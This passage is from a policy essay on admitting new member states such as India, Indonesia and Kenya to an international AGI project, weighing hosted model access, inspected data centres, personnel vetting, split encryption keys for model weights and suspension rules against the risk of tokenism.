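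There is also evidence that including a state may not change its aims. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. Sharing the technology made the test easier. India's relations with both countries have improved greatly since, but the case is a good reason to give new members benefits that they cannot easily divert to other uses.

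The argument also supports sharing benefits more than it supports granting seats. If India would spy because it fears missing out on medicine, growth or military security, reliable access to those benefits might remove much of the motive without giving India a vote. A seat would help more if India mainly feared that the founders would use AGI against it, because its delegates could see what the founders were planning.

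### Ways to grade access

Under **hosted use**, customers send requests to a model over a network and receive answers, while the weights stay in the project's data centre. Urenco's technology offers a precedent. Enrichment plants in France and New Mexico use its centrifuges as "black boxes", so the plants can enrich uranium without having the designs. France accepted this arrangement even though it has nuclear weapons, so hosted use need not imply that a country is backward or untrustworthy. The main weakness of hosted use for AI is that customers can train cheaper copies of the model on its answers. The project could limit this by checking who its customers are and looking for unusually heavy use.

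Inspected data centres would suit countries that want chips on their own soil. Inspectors could check seals, count the chips and review records of who had used them, which would address both smuggling and remote rental. If the project also wanted to run its models in Jakarta, it could start with older ones, whose theft would matter less.

Governments would vet individuals by checking their finances, foreign contacts and travel before giving them access, and would limit each person's access to what the job required. Vetting reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and it failed to stop Delisle and Teixeira. American law adds an obstacle, because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country.

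Splitting the key has the largest effect on the security cost of adding members. Under Forethought's plan, a thief would need key parts from six of the nine founders to unlock stored weights. Even if each part had a 10 per cent chance of leaking each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least six leaking in the same year would be about 1 in 16,000. With ten founders and a threshold of seven, it would be about 1 in 110,000. Adding a keyholder and raising the threshold would therefore make the stored weights safer, provided that the project replaced the parts regularly so that leaks from different years didn't add up.

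But a split key does not protect a model while it is running. The number of places where the model runs therefore matters much more than the number of governments holding part of the key. India could become a tenth founder, with a vote and part of the key, at little risk to the weights if it did not host a data centre running the best models.

### Can a safe member be a real one?

Being unable to copy the weights would not in itself make India a token member, since Canada could not copy them either if the encryption worked. Forethought's draft treaty does not require every founder to host a data centre. If India and New Zealand both went without one, India would have less reason to feel that the others distrusted it.

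The harder conflict is over information. A government cannot vote sensibly on releasing a model if it has seen only a summary from the people who want to release it. Its delegates could read the full test results in a secure room, without taking copies, and its own experts could test the model through hosted access. This would satisfy the second question in the test for tokenism, whether a member can see what insiders see. It would also expose some plans, but the founders should accept that risk if they want the new member's consent to be meaningful.

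These arrangements would still fall short of what India has asked for. At the BRICS summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that the Global South "must have equal participation in the development of future technologies", as The Hitavada reports. Testing a finished model would not give India a part in developing it. Jobs for vetted Indian engineers would help, but they would also expose the training methods to more people, and encryption cannot protect those methods.

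If Indonesia or Kenya joined as associates, the safest package could easily make their membership nominal. A country with hosted access, inspected chips and no vote is a customer, and it accepts inspections that other customers might not face. The founders could make associate status more meaningful at no risk to the weights by giving associates a joint veto over cuts to their access and a role in designing safety tests.

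Suspension is the security measure that could most easily make membership worthless. The project would have to be able to cut off a member within hours if it suspected a leak. But if the United States could do this alone and indefinitely, every other right would depend on its goodwill, and it might treat a dispute over tariffs or Russian missiles as a security matter. The treaty could let any founder freeze another member's access to secrets for 30 days, after which the freeze would lapse unless two-thirds of the other founders renewed it. The suspended member would keep its vote and its benefits during the freeze, since neither reveals the model weights.
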